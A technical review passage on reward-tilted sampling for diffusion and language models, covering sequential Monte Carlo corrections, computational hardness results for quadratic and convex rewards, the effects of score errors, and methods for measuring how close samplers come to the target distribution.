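The correction is largest where the label changes the score most, typically while the outcome is still undecided. Guidance gives these states too little weight. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, the difference between the scores with and without the label is proportional to x, so particles far from zero gain weight, which widens a distribution that guidance had made too narrow.

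For a general reward, the sampler can follow the same kind of path from noise to p* as interacting particle guidance, with a reward term that rises from 0 to λr. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (Howard and Nüsken, 2026) gives the matching correction, in which the log-weight grows at the rate at which this term rises along the unguided flow. The paper also extends the method to rewards for whole distributions, such as a reward for variety, where each particle's weight depends on the other particles. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) allows targets built from several models, including mixtures and ratios of their densities, with an optional reward tilt. Its samples closely matched the exact answer for Gaussians, and the only other test used handwritten digits.

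Unlike TDS, the correctors assume the learned scores are exact. TDS compares two step rules that it can evaluate directly. The correctors use the scores to work out how the base model's density changes over time, so errors in the scores cause errors in the weights that more particles can't remove. *RNE* (He, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2025) derives TDS, Feynman–Kac steering and the correctors from one formula, which compares a path's probability under the noising process with its probability under the denoising process. The formula accepts any proposal, but it requires either a perfectly trained model or a setup in which the unknown terms cancel.

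### Discrete diffusion

Discrete diffusion models start from masked or scrambled symbols and jump from one state to another at certain rates. Lee, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo*, prove that guidance in these models has the same bias as in continuous ones. To sample from p(x) p(z|x)^α, the exact method multiplies the rate of a jump from x to y by

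E[p(z|x₀)^α | y] / E[p(z|x₀)^α | x].

Guidance again takes the average before the power. Lee and colleagues correct this by giving each path the weight

W = [p(path) / q(path)] · [p(path|z) / p(path)]^α.

They tested the correction on 30 small problems of each size, using 50,000 samples and measuring KL(p*‖samples) in nats.

| Number of possible outputs | Guidance | Guidance with SMC |
|---|---|---|
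| 9 | 0.074 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.081 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 6.69 | 1.73 |
| 40,000 | 12.91 | 5.95 |

SMC has the lower average error in every row, although the results for 9 outputs vary too much between problems to show a clear difference. The remaining errors in the last two rows are hard to interpret because, with 50,000 samples and 40,000 possible outputs, even a perfect sampler could miss many outputs by chance.

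In larger experiments on text, SMC improved control over sentiment and toxicity when guidance was weak or moderate. When the task was to fill in missing text, a simpler method known to be biased did better than both guidance and SMC. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a poorly learned guidance term, for which SMC could not fully compensate.

### Learned estimates for text

An autoregressive language model can evaluate ĥ for every candidate token, so it doesn't need a gradient. In the twisted SMC of Zhao and colleagues, a network learns ĥ in advance, so that p(s)ĥ(s) matches the target's distribution over unfinished texts s. The proposal then picks token v with probability proportional to p(v|s)ĥ(sv). They show that this choice minimises the variance of the next weight, which becomes

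W = Σᵥ p(v|s) ĥ(sv) / ĥ(s).

If ĥ = h, the token recursion implies that this weight is always 1, so a single particle is an exact sample. Otherwise, W measures how far ĥ is from satisfying the recursion at s. The reward model is usually another network, and running it on every candidate for the last token would take too long. The proposal therefore uses a learned substitute for the exponential reward at that token, and the final weight includes the ratio of the true exponential reward to the substitute.

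We can use the formula for W to see how accurate a score for partial answers has to be. Suppose every W is within 1% of 1. In the worst case, where each text's errors all go in the same direction, the total weights of two texts can differ by a factor of about 7 after 100 tokens and about 500 million after 1,000. To keep this worst-case factor fixed, the error per token must be inversely proportional to the length of the text. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so they accumulate much more slowly.

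The score also has to predict the right quantity. A model that rates how well written a partial answer is, or predicts its average final reward, can violate the recursion badly even if it is perfectly accurate. With such a score, SMC still converges to the right distribution as the number of particles grows, but it may need far more particles.

### What the limit leaves open

The convergence theorems hold as the number of particles K goes to infinity, but most experiments use between 2 and 100. Wu and colleagues note that if particles are weighted only at the end, an accurate estimate requires a number of particles exponential in KL(p*‖p). In the ten-coordinate example used for rejection sampling, each coordinate's reward peaks at 2 instead of 3, so each coordinate's target is N(1.33, 0.33). The divergence is about 1.1 nats per coordinate, or 11 nats in total, which suggests on the order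 of e¹¹ ≈ 60,000 particles. Resampling along the way can reduce this number by splitting one large change into many small ones, but only if ĥ is informative early enough. For example, if a proof can fail at its last line and nothing before that line shows whether it will, resampling partial proofs doesn't help.

When ĥ is poor, nearly all the weight collapses onto a few particles, and resampling fills the batch with copies of them. Lee and colleagues found that 16 particles steered toward the digit 4 had all become the same image. They restored variety by resampling only the quarter of particles with the highest weights and the quarter with the lowest each time, which leaves the target unchanged.

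Resampling reduces variety even when the weights are equal. Drawing 16 particles with replacement from 16 keeps about 10 different ones on average, and after roughly 30 rounds all 16 typically descend from a single original particle. Copies made early in a diffusion run become different again because each receives its own noise, but copies made near the end stay almost identical. Many samplers therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold.

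A batch of near-identical images doesn't prove that the sampler has the wrong distribution. If each run gave one correct draw, a user could get the right variety by taking one image from each of many runs, at K times the computation per image. But a run with finite K is biased, and pooling runs equally doesn't remove that bias. Weighting each run by its estimate of Z removes it in the limit of many runs, because the product of the average weights is an unbiased estimate of Z, as Zhao and colleagues show. The runs' weights can be very uneven, just as particles' weights can. The same estimates of Z also give bounds on the distance from p*.

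Losing a mode early causes a more serious error. Suppose the target is half arctic and half red foxes, but early in generation ĥ undervalues the arctic ones by a factor of 100. Only about 1% of the particles would then lead to an arctic fox. With K = 16, there is an 85% chance that no such particle survives, and later weights cannot bring the mode back. In the other runs, the surviving particle's weight later rises by a factor of 100 relative to the rest, so it is usually the one returned. On average, only about 13% of the returned foxes are arctic. With the same ĥ and K = 1,000, the share is about 49%.

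### Bounds for a finite number of particles

Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, a paper from July 2026, separate the error that more particles remove from the error that they don't. Their bound covers the average of any quantity that grows at most quadratically in x, which includes means and second moments. It has the form

C/√K + starting error + step-size error + score error + potential error.

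Only the first term shrinks as K grows. The starting error comes from starting with pure Gaussian noise instead of fully noised data. The step-size error is proportional to the square root of the step size. The score error depends on the network's accuracy at the states steered particles visit, which may be rare in the training data. The potential error measures how much the implemented weights differ from weights that would lead to the target, and it can be zero if the implemented weights multiply to exp(λ r).

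Strasman and colleagues define the target by tilting the distribution of the training data. If the target is instead the tilted version of the distribution the base model actually produces, the starting, step-size and score errors are part of the base model, not errors of the sampler. With correct weights, TDS and Feynman–Kac steering then have only the error that shrinks with K, but the correctors still have the score error in their weights.

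The paper illustrates the bound with a mixture of four Gaussians. The error kept falling roughly in proportion to 1/√K with exact denoising steps, but levelled off with approximate steps and a deliberately wrong score.

The bound also multiplies each local error by a factor that shrinks as more steps follow the error. In the experiment, disturbing one early step changed the final probability of a mode less than disturbing a late one. The factors are small only if later steps can move misplaced probability back to the right regions. Between well-separated modes they may be close to 1, so the fox example need not contradict this result. The theorem shows that the constants are finite, but it does not give the number of particles needed for a real image model.

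### Keeping the weights even

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DriftLite*, reduce weight collapse by moving the particles better. If qₜ is the intermediate target, the sampler can add any extra drift b to the particles' movement, provided that it also changes the log-weights at the rate

∇·b + b · ∇ log qₜ.

This freedom lets DriftLite choose the b that makes the weights vary least. A perfect choice would keep all the weights equal, and it solves the same equation as the velocity in interacting particle guidance. DriftLite approximates the solution by combining three directions that are already available: the reward gradient, the base score and the drift of the noising process. Finding the best combination means solving at most three linear equations per step. DriftLite still uses the weights, so a poor b wastes particles but doesn't change the target. The method assumes exact scores and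 a twice-differentiable reward.

Ren and colleagues tested DriftLite on the task of sharpening a 30-dimensional Gaussian mixture, with exact scores, by raising it to a power. Guidance alone gave visibly biased samples and ordinary guided SMC lost modes, while DriftLite sampled the correct modes. It also reduced the variance that causes collapse by several orders of magnitude. In a harder task, predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, 37% of the unsteered structures were physically valid, compared with 84% for ordinary guided SMC and 86% for DriftLite. Ordinary guided SMC therefore achieved most of the improvement without the extra drift, but we can't tell how much the weights contributed because there was no run that used guidance alone.

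In *Ψ-Sampler*, Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) instead use computation to choose the starting particles. They argue that late in generation the reward gradient has little effect, because its influence shrinks along with the fresh noise, and that the modes are poorly connected. Their method draws the starting particles from a Markov chain over the starting noise, with a target proportional to p(x) exp(λ r(x̂₀)). The starting noise for FLUX has 65,536 dimensions, and an ordinary Langevin sampler with a Metropolis–Hastings test would reject nearly every move in that space unless its steps were tiny. They therefore use a variant designed to maintain its acceptance rate in high dimensions.

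Sampling the starting noise from a tilted distribution can help only if the noise already determines something about the image, which it doesn't in the idealised diffusion process. But developers often distil recent models to generate images in a few steps, which gives them nearly straight paths and clear predictions from the beginning. For these models, the correct starting distribution is tilted. The starting weights in SMC correct for this in principle, but they can be very uneven, and sampling directly from the tilted distribution avoids the need for them.

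### Shortcuts that lose the guarantee

Returning only the highest-reward particle is a tempting shortcut, but it does not sample p*. Even if the particles were perfect independent draws from p*, this would be best-of-K applied to p* instead of p. In the fox example with K = 4, about 94% of the returned foxes would be arctic instead of 50%, the same share as if the user had set λ to 4.9 instead of 2.2. The example images that Singhal and colleagues show are the highest-reward particles out of four, so they demonstrate what the method can find but not how often p* would produce such images.

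A method called SVDD keeps the candidate with the highest reward at every step and copies it. Singhal and colleagues describe its target as the limit of infinite λ, and note that the copying reduces variety.

Leaving p/q out of the weights counts the reward twice. If guidance already sampled p* exactly, weighting its outputs by exp(λ r) would produce the distribution proportional to p exp(2λ r), and 90% of the foxes would be arctic. With ordinary biased guidance, the same weighting tilts whatever distribution guidance samples.

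Changing the starting distribution has a similar effect. Yoon and colleagues use a simple baseline that draws many starting noises and keeps those with the highest predicted rewards. This replaces the starting distribution with a best-of-n version of it, and the later weights can't correct for the change because they don't include it.

A sampler that ignores the final weights and treats all finished particles equally skips the last correction. In the two-word example, this would return the share of texts that start with A to 14.7%.

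## For which rewards can any efficient method sample the target?

Rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo reach the reward-tilted distribution with enough draws or particles, but the number they need can grow exponentially. Whether another algorithm could avoid this growth depends on the shape of the reward. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) largely answer this question for linear and quadratic rewards in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*.

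In this setting, the algorithm can obtain the exact base score at any point and noise level, an idealised version of having a trained diffusion model. It must produce samples whose distribution is within a small Wasserstein distance of p*, in time polynomial in the dimension and the required accuracy. Without a reward, ordinary diffusion sampling meets this standard for any base model with bounded outputs.

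The NP-hardness results below assume that no NP-hard problem is in BPP, as most computer scientists believe. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. BPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

### Linear rewards

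Suppose that λr(x) = v·x, so each coordinate of the output adds to the reward in proportion to its value. With the noising process xₜ = aₜx₀ + σₜz, the density of the noised target is

p*ₜ(x) ∝ ∫ p(x₀) exp(v·x₀ − ‖x − aₜx₀‖²/(2σₜ²)) dx₀.

Completing the square turns the exponent into

v·x/aₜ − ‖x + (σₜ²/aₜ)v − aₜx₀‖²/(2σₜ²) + constant.

The first term doesn't depend on x₀, so it comes out of the integral. What remains is the base density at a shifted point. Taking logs and gradients gives

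∇ log p*ₜ(x) = v/aₜ + ∇ log pₜ(x + (σₜ²/aₜ)v).

Exact steering toward a linear reward therefore takes one evaluation of the base score per step, the same as unsteered generation. It needs no completions and no gradient through the network.

In the earlier example with data at −1 and 1, r(x) = x and λ = 2, aₜ = σₜ = 1, so the shift is 2, and the base score at x is tanh(x) − x. At xₜ = 0 the formula gives 2 + tanh(2) − 2 ≈ 0.96, which is the exact push. At xₜ = −2 it also gives the exact push, again about 0.96, whereas eight sampled completions gave an average push of 0.20.

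The blueness reward that Dandapanthula and Boffi used is linear in the pixels, so the formula would apply to a model that adds noise to pixels directly. FLUX.1 instead generates a compressed representation that a second network decodes, and blueness isn't linear in that representation.

*Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (McDonald, 2026) extends the formula to rewards with an extra term −(s/2)‖x‖², where s ≥ 0. Observing xₜ already weights each clean image x₀ by the exponential of the sum of a term linear in x₀ and a term proportional to ‖x₀‖², and the reward changes only the coefficients of these two terms. The denoised prediction for the target is therefore the base model's prediction at a different point and a lower noise level, where aₜ²/σₜ² is higher by s.

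This covers the reward −(x − a)² from the Gaussian examples, and its multidimensional version if that penalises every direction equally. With exact scores, a sampler can steer toward such a reward without bias for any base model.

### Can a trained network answer at the shifted points?

The shift (σₜ²/aₜ)v grows without limit as the noise increases. At aₜ = 0.1 it is about ten times v, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. A network trained on noised outputs of the base model has had almost no training examples that far out. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* that no noise schedule avoids the problem. They add a small quadratic term, which keeps the noise level of the query below a fixed limit. In their main image model they tilt a vector of fixed length, so the extra term doesn't change the target.

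That vector is an embedding from CLIP, a network that represents an image's content as a list of numbers. Many rewards that are complicated functions of the pixels are roughly linear in such an embedding. If r̂ is a linear approximation to r, and the two are jointly Gaussian under the base model, Karczewski and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two tilted distributions is

(λ²/2) · Var[r − r̂] = (1 − R²) · KL(p‖p*),

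where R² is the share of the reward's variance that r̂ explains. An approximation with R² = 0.9 leaves a tenth of the original divergence, and doubling λ quadruples the error.

Another approach is to train the network to be accurate at the points that steering will query. McDonald and Bartlett (2026) do this in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models* for outputs written as strings of +1s and −1s. All such strings have the same norm, so quadratic terms cancel, and many combinations of point and noise level have the same correct prediction. During training, McDonald and Bartlett randomly rescale the coordinates before adding noise, which makes some training points resemble the shifted points that steering will query.

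They also make any yes/no reward linear, however complicated its rule, by appending it to the output as an extra coordinate equal to 1 or −1. This doesn't contradict the hardness results below, because the network has to learn the joint distribution of outputs and rewards from labelled examples. The difficult computation moves into training, and the developer has to choose the reward in advance.

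McDonald and Bartlett's test on 4×4 Sudoku, which has 288 valid grids, distinguishes errors in the steering formula from errors in the trained network. They steered toward valid grids and collected 3,000 of them with the exact denoiser and 3,000 with the trained network. The exact denoiser's samples passed a test of whether all 288 grids were equally likely. The network's samples covered 287 of the grids but clearly failed the test (p < 0.0001). For ordinary 9×9 Sudoku, 5% of the training grids were valid, and a tilt of λ = 3 should raise this share to 95%. With the network, 87% of the samples were valid.

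### Penalties in a single direction

The target is easy to sample when the reward is a quadratic penalty that acts equally in all directions, but sampling can be intractable when the penalty acts in just one direction. Moitra and colleagues prove the intractability using PARTITION, an NP-hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers w₁, …, w_d can be split into two groups with equal sums. This is equivalent to asking whether some string x of +1s and −1s satisfies w·x = 0.

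The base model picks each sign by a fair coin flip, so its scores are easy to compute at every noise level. The reward is −(w·x)², with λ = d + 5. A balanced split has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1. For any other split, w·x is a non-zero whole number, so its weight is at most e^(−(d+5)). There are at most 2^d unbalanced splits, so their total weight is less than 0.01. Flipping every sign of a balanced split gives another balanced split, so if any exist, their total weight is at least 2. The target then gives them a probability of at least 2/2.01, or 99.5%.

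An efficient sampler would therefore solve PARTITION. One could draw a sample, take the sign of each coordinate and check whether the groups balance. If a balanced split exists, the check succeeds more than 90% of the time, even if the sampler has a Wasserstein error of 1/4, and otherwise it never succeeds.

However, PARTITION is hard only when the numbers are exponentially large. For small numbers, a computer can quickly list every possible group sum. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a sampler whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the reward's coefficients. Moitra and colleagues think such a sampler is unlikely to exist but leave the question open.

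With many directions, sampling can be intractable even without large coefficients. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) consider the reward for matching m noisy linear measurements of an image in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*. They assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, exist. This is a basic assumption of cryptography. In their base model, each output contains a random string s and the value f(s) of a one-way function. Such a pair is easy to generate, but if the measurements reveal f(s), a correct sampler has to invert f to return s.

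Gupta and colleagues also rule out the scores as the source of the difficulty. They encode f(s) as tiny offsets in the output, which disappear at high noise levels, and prove that a network of polynomial size can approximate the scores everywhere, so unsteered sampling is provably fast. If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, steered sampling takes time exponential in m. Rejection sampling is then close to the best general method, and sequential Monte Carlo needs exponentially many particles in the worst case.

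### Why rewards that curve upward are easier

Changing the sign of the reward makes the one-direction case tractable. Let λr(x) = (w·x)²/2, which favours outputs far from zero in the direction w, on either side. Moitra and colleagues use an identity known as the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform:

exp(u²/2) = E[exp(uz)], where z is standard Gaussian.

With u = w·x, the target is a mixture of linear tilts with v = zw. The sampler first picks z, which sets the direction and strength of the tilt, and then runs the linear method. To pick z with the right probability, it needs the average of exp(z w·x) under the base model for each z on a grid. Estimating this average directly could take exponentially many samples, so the sampler moves from 0 to z in small steps, estimates the ratio of the averages at consecutive steps, and multiplies the ratios.

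The same identity for exp(−u²/2) requires imaginary values of z, which don't correspond to any distribution one could sample.

When a reward depends on several directions, the grid grows exponentially with the number of directions. This growth is unavoidable in general. Moitra and colleagues show that upward-curving quadratics in many directions can encode MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Because their proof uses small coefficients, it also rules out samplers whose running time grows polynomially with the coefficients.

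In a later paper, Moitra and colleagues extend the positive result from quadratics to any convex reward of few dimensions. Let λr(x) = f(Ax), where A reduces the output to k numbers, f is convex, and f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose these k numbers always lie in a ball of radius R. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Cover the ball with m grid points, where m is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, and take the tangent plane to f at each.
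2. Add the exponentials of the tangent planes and multiply by e. The logarithm of the result, G, is never below f and never more than 1 + log m above it.
3. Sample from the base model tilted by G. Since exp(G) is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, this is a mixture of m linear tilts.
4. Accept the sample with probability exp(f − G), and otherwise return to step 3.

The acceptance probability is at least 1/(em), where m is the number of tilts. The running time is polynomial in the dimension of the output, the accuracy and (1 + 4LR)^k. For LR = 10 and k = 1, the method needs at most 41 tilts and about 111 proposals per sample on average, while plain rejection sampling could need e²⁰ (about 485 million) draws. At k = 5, the bound on m rises to 116 million. L includes the steering strength, so stronger steering takes more computation.

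The method requires a convex reward. A soft maximum of several linear scores is convex, so the method can favour images that do well on at least one of several criteria. The requirement excludes a soft minimum, which favours images that do well on all the criteria, because it is concave. It also excludes rewards for matching a measurement or staying near a target value, which are concave too.

### The same rewards under a Wasserstein penalty

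Under the squared Wasserstein penalty, each base output y moves to the point x that maximises λr(x) − ‖x − y‖², for a suitable scaling of λ. When r is concave, this expression has a single peak, and standard optimisation methods find it quickly. The reward −(w·x)², which encodes PARTITION, is concave, so it becomes easy to optimise under this penalty.

The problem becomes easy because its answer no longer solves PARTITION. Take the numbers 3, 1 and 2, start from the signs (1, 1, 1), and set λ = 1. The best move is to (−0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which cuts the imbalance from 6 to 0.4. But the entries of this point aren't ±1, so it doesn't split the numbers into two groups, and the base model could never have produced it. Under the KL penalty, every output must be one the base model can produce, so the sampler has to find a balanced split among 2^d candidates.

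| Reward | KL target | Wasserstein target |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Quadratic penalty, equal in all directions | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Quadratic penalty in one direction | NP-hard with exponentially large coefficients | Polynomial time |
| Convex, few dimensions | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Convex quadratic, many dimensions | NP-hard | NP-hard |

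(The last Wasserstein result is for a cap on the distance instead of a penalty.)

### What worst-case hardness means for trained models

These theorems rule out a sampler that is fast and accurate for every base model and every reward in a class. So if the assumptions hold, no improvement to gradient guidance can make it exact, fast and fully general. But sampling may still be easy for a particular image model and reward.

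Whether sampling is hard depends on the reward's size as well as its shape. Rejection sampling is fast in any dimension when λ times the range of the reward is small, so sampling can be hard only when that product grows with the size of the problem, as it does in the PARTITION example.

In *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) describe the cryptographic base model as "adversarial, bizarre" and expect real images to behave better. They prove that matching linear measurements takes polynomial time if the base model is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density curves downward everywhere. For other base models, a rough initial guess is enough if the density is nearly log-concave around it. In the cryptographic example, such a guess would already identify s, leaving only one Gaussian to sample from. They conclude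 that the only difficulty may be finding the right region.

That fits the earlier examples where guidance put the wrong share of samples in each mode. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) likewise argues that scores at low noise contain enough information to sample correctly within any small neighbourhood in polynomial time.

Other kinds of structure help too. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) gives a polynomial-time sampler for signals with only a few non-zero coordinates, using nearly the minimum number of random measurements. But some ordinary rewards look more like the hard cases. For example, it is easy to check whether a program passes its tests, but it can be very hard to find one that does.

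### Errors in the score

The positive results of Moitra and colleagues assume exact scores, but a trained network's scores are accurate only on average over noised outputs of the base model. If the tilt makes some outputs 1,000 times as likely, the mean squared error over the target's noised outputs can be up to 1,000 times as large as over the base model's. The shift formula requires scores at points even further from the base model's typical noised outputs, where a small average error over the base model gives no useful guarantee.

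A method that uses only the score at zero noise is especially sensitive to errors in that score. Gu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores*, construct one score estimate that fits both N(0, 1) and N(R, 1). The estimate switches from one distribution's score to the other's in the gap between them, where neither has much probability. At R = 15 the distributions hardly overlap, but the estimate's mean squared error is below 0.0001 for both, and no algorithm given only this estimate can determine which one to sample. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, prove a related failure for Langevin dynamics in high dimensions. These results matter for steering because zero noise is the only level at which the target's score is the base score plus λ∇r.

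Scores at all noise levels remove this ambiguity, because enough noise makes the two Gaussians overlap, and no single estimate can be accurate for both. This is why unsteered diffusion tolerates small average errors in the score. Xun and colleagues recover some of this tolerance for steering by changing the target gradually, so that the sampler never evaluates the score far from the network's training data. Their proof assumes the log-concavity condition and a bound on the average fourth power of the error. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of score errors for general base models as an open problem.

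## What do measurements on real models show?

Researchers can compare a sampler's output with the exact target for a Gaussian or a language with only 32 texts. For a large model, they can compute the reward of any output but not the normalising constant Z, the average of exp(λ r) over everything the model could produce. Most papers therefore report average reward, variety or image quality. None of these measures the distance from p*, so a method can do well on all three while sampling a different distribution.

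### Trapping log Z between two bounds

Zhao and colleagues measure the distance by bounding log Z from above and below. Sequential Monte Carlo gives an estimate of Z that is right on average, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, so averaging the logarithm over many runs gives a lower bound on log Z.

The upper bound requires an exact sample from p*. The algorithm includes this sample among the K particles and keeps at least one copy of it at every resampling step, while treating the other K − 1 particles as usual. A run that includes the exact sample produces high weights more often than an ordinary run, and its average log estimate is at least log Z.

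The difference between the bounds is at least the symmetrised KL divergence, KL(q‖p*) + KL(p*‖q), where q is the distribution of the single output that an ordinary run returns. The lower bound is below log Z by exactly the KL divergence from ordinary runs to planted runs, counting everything random in a run, including all the particles and resampling choices. The upper bound is above log Z by the divergence in the other direction. An ordinary run returns a draw from q, and a planted run contains a draw from p*. Keeping only these draws and ignoring the rest of the run can't increase either divergence.

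In the fox example, Z is 1.8 and log Z is 0.59. The table shows the bounds for soft best-of-n, the simplest case, which draws K foxes from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference | True symmetrised KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.0005 |

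A small difference proves that the sampler is accurate, but a large one doesn't prove that it is inaccurate, because at K = 100 the difference is more than 30 times the true divergence.

The upper bound also holds only on average over exact samples. With K = 4 and a single planted red fox, the average log estimate is 0.31, well below the true log Z. Planting a sample from the method under test is worse. If that method never produces arctic foxes, the planted fox will be red, every particle will have a weight of 1, and both bounds will be 0. Their difference will then be zero even though the method misses half of the target.

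Rejection sampling can supply exact samples if the desired outputs aren't too rare. Zhao and colleagues get exact samples another way for infilling, where the model has to write a passage that leads into a given ending. They let the base model write 25 tokens and treat the last 10 as the given ending, so the first 15 are an exact sample from the distribution of passages given that ending. The same method would work for image restoration, where one would generate an image and then simulate a noisy measurement of it. However, it only creates problems that are typical of the base model, so it can't test a sampler on an unusual request.

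### What the bounds found

Zhao and colleagues first used TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The target was the model's distribution over stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story. Weighting finished stories from the base model generally failed because none qualified. Resampling unfinished stories with a learned estimate of h eventually brought the two bounds together, which showed that the samples were nearly exact. When the learned estimate also guided the choice of tokens, the bounds met with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no visible difference.

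Once log Z is known, it is also possible to measure any sampler that can state the probability of its own outputs, including a fine-tuned model:

KL(q‖p*) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x) − λ r(x)] + log Z

The reverse divergence can be estimated the same way, except that the average must be taken over exact samples. Zhao and colleagues compared single draws from token-by-token steering with two kinds of reinforcement learning. PPO, a standard method for fine-tuning language models, minimises KL(q‖p*) here. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(p*‖q), which severely penalises missing outputs. Each cell gives KL(q‖p*) and then KL(p*‖q), in nats.

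| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, h learned by contrast | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Steering, h learned from the recursion | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

The contrastive method raises the estimate of h on texts that resemble samples from p* and lowers it on texts that the current estimate favours. The reviews came from GPT-2 Medium. The toxicity target here weighted stories by their probability of being toxic instead of applying a cutoff. The infilling figures are averages over 2,000 endings.

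On toxic stories, PPO was closest to the target when divergence was measured in one direction, but further away than DPG and contrastive steering in the other. This pattern would fit a model that has dropped some of the target's outputs, which comparing average rewards could easily miss. None of the methods was very close to the target. A divergence of 1.1 nats means a typical draw is about three times as probable under the sampler as under p*. The errors were far larger on infilling, though weighting several particles would reduce them.

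*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) trains estimates of h for text and image diffusion models, and reports better alignment scores than other inference-time methods with the same budget. These scores are evidence of higher reward, but they don't show that the sampled distribution is closer to p*. The image studies below also compare scores, and any that measure distance from the target do so only on toy problems.

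### Cheaper checks

**Effective sample size** takes almost no extra computation, because sequential Monte Carlo already computes the weights. But it only measures how evenly the weights are spread over the particles that the sampler found. If 16 foxes drawn from the base model are all red, which happens 19% of the time, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 16, the maximum. If one of them is arctic, the sampler has found the missing mode, but the effective sample size falls to 6.

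A long run of rejection sampling gives exact samples to compare with, but it is practical only when steering is weak. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that unsteered Stable Diffusion v1.5 takes 7.07 seconds to generate four images on an A100. At that speed, if λ times the range of the reward is 3, each exact sample takes at most 20 draws on average, and a thousand samples take at most about 10 hours. If the product is 10, the upper bound for a thousand samples is more than a year. Steered and exact samples can also match in average reward and differ in everything else, so agreement is evidence only about the statistics compared.

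**Rewards that the sampler did not use** can reveal reward hacking. If the steering reward rises while other measures of the same quality fall, the steering reward has probably stopped measuring that quality. As with the FLUX.1 images, though, neither this pattern nor a loss of variety shows whether the problem comes from the sampler or the target distribution.

**The response to steering strength** is a more direct test. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) show in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* that as λ increases, the average reward under p* rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. They use this to choose a steering strength, but it also provides a way to detect a faulty sampler. For plug-in guidance on the Gaussian with its reward peak at 3, the rewards at λ = 1 have a variance of 0.065, so the average reward should be rising at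 that rate. Instead it falls at a rate of 0.36, because stronger guidance carries the outputs further past the peak. A few runs at neighbouring values of λ would reveal the error. A sampler confined to one mode can still pass this test if it tilts correctly within that mode.

**Reward at equal KL** is the strongest of these checks when it is available. Since λE_q[r] − KL(q‖p) equals log Z − KL(q‖p*), and Z is the same for every sampler, the sampler with the higher value is closer to the target p*. This comparison needs no exact sample or estimate of Z, but it requires the probability of each output under the steered sampler. That probability is easy to compute for a fine-tuned language model. Guided diffusion with random steps gives only the probability of the whole path, so the measured divergence from the base model can be too high. The resulting score still gives an upper bound on the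 divergence from p*, but it may rank two methods in the wrong order.

### How missing the target can raise the score

Fixing λ also fixes the average reward under p*, so a ranking by reward places an exact sampler below any sampler that exceeds that average. In the fox example, an exact sampler has an average reward of 0.5, while best-of-20 has 0.88 because it draws far too many arctic foxes. Gradient guidance can also rank above an exact sampler by concentrating its outputs around the peak of the reward.

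Experimenters often make this problem worse by returning only the highest-reward particle. They may also tune each method's steering strength separately, so the methods have different target distributions. Both choices are reasonable for producing one good picture, but they make the reward uninformative about sampling accuracy.

### Tempered sequential Monte Carlo against fine-tuning

*Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) gives some evidence of both higher reward and closeness to p*, but on different models. Its method, DAS, is a version of the Twisted Diffusion Sampler that phases in the reward gradually. This tempering keeps early predictions of the finished image, which are unreliable, from eliminating too many particles.

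On two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, DAS had the smallest estimated Wasserstein distance from the target and covered every mode. Fine-tuned models missed modes, and approximate guidance produced samples with low rewards.

The DAS experiments steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 toward an aesthetic score or toward PickScore, a model of human preferences. DAS matched or exceeded fine-tuning on the steering reward. It raised that reward much more than the guidance methods did, but stayed close to them on other preference models and on variety. These results are good evidence of less reward hacking, but they don't measure the distance from the reward-tilted distribution p*.

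In a further experiment, each method could query the aesthetic scorer only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute reward from the scores. The best fine-tuned model reached an aesthetic score of 6.88, but its ImageReward, which it wasn't trained to optimise, was −0.31. The corresponding version of DAS reached 6.77, with an ImageReward of 1.25 and more varied images.

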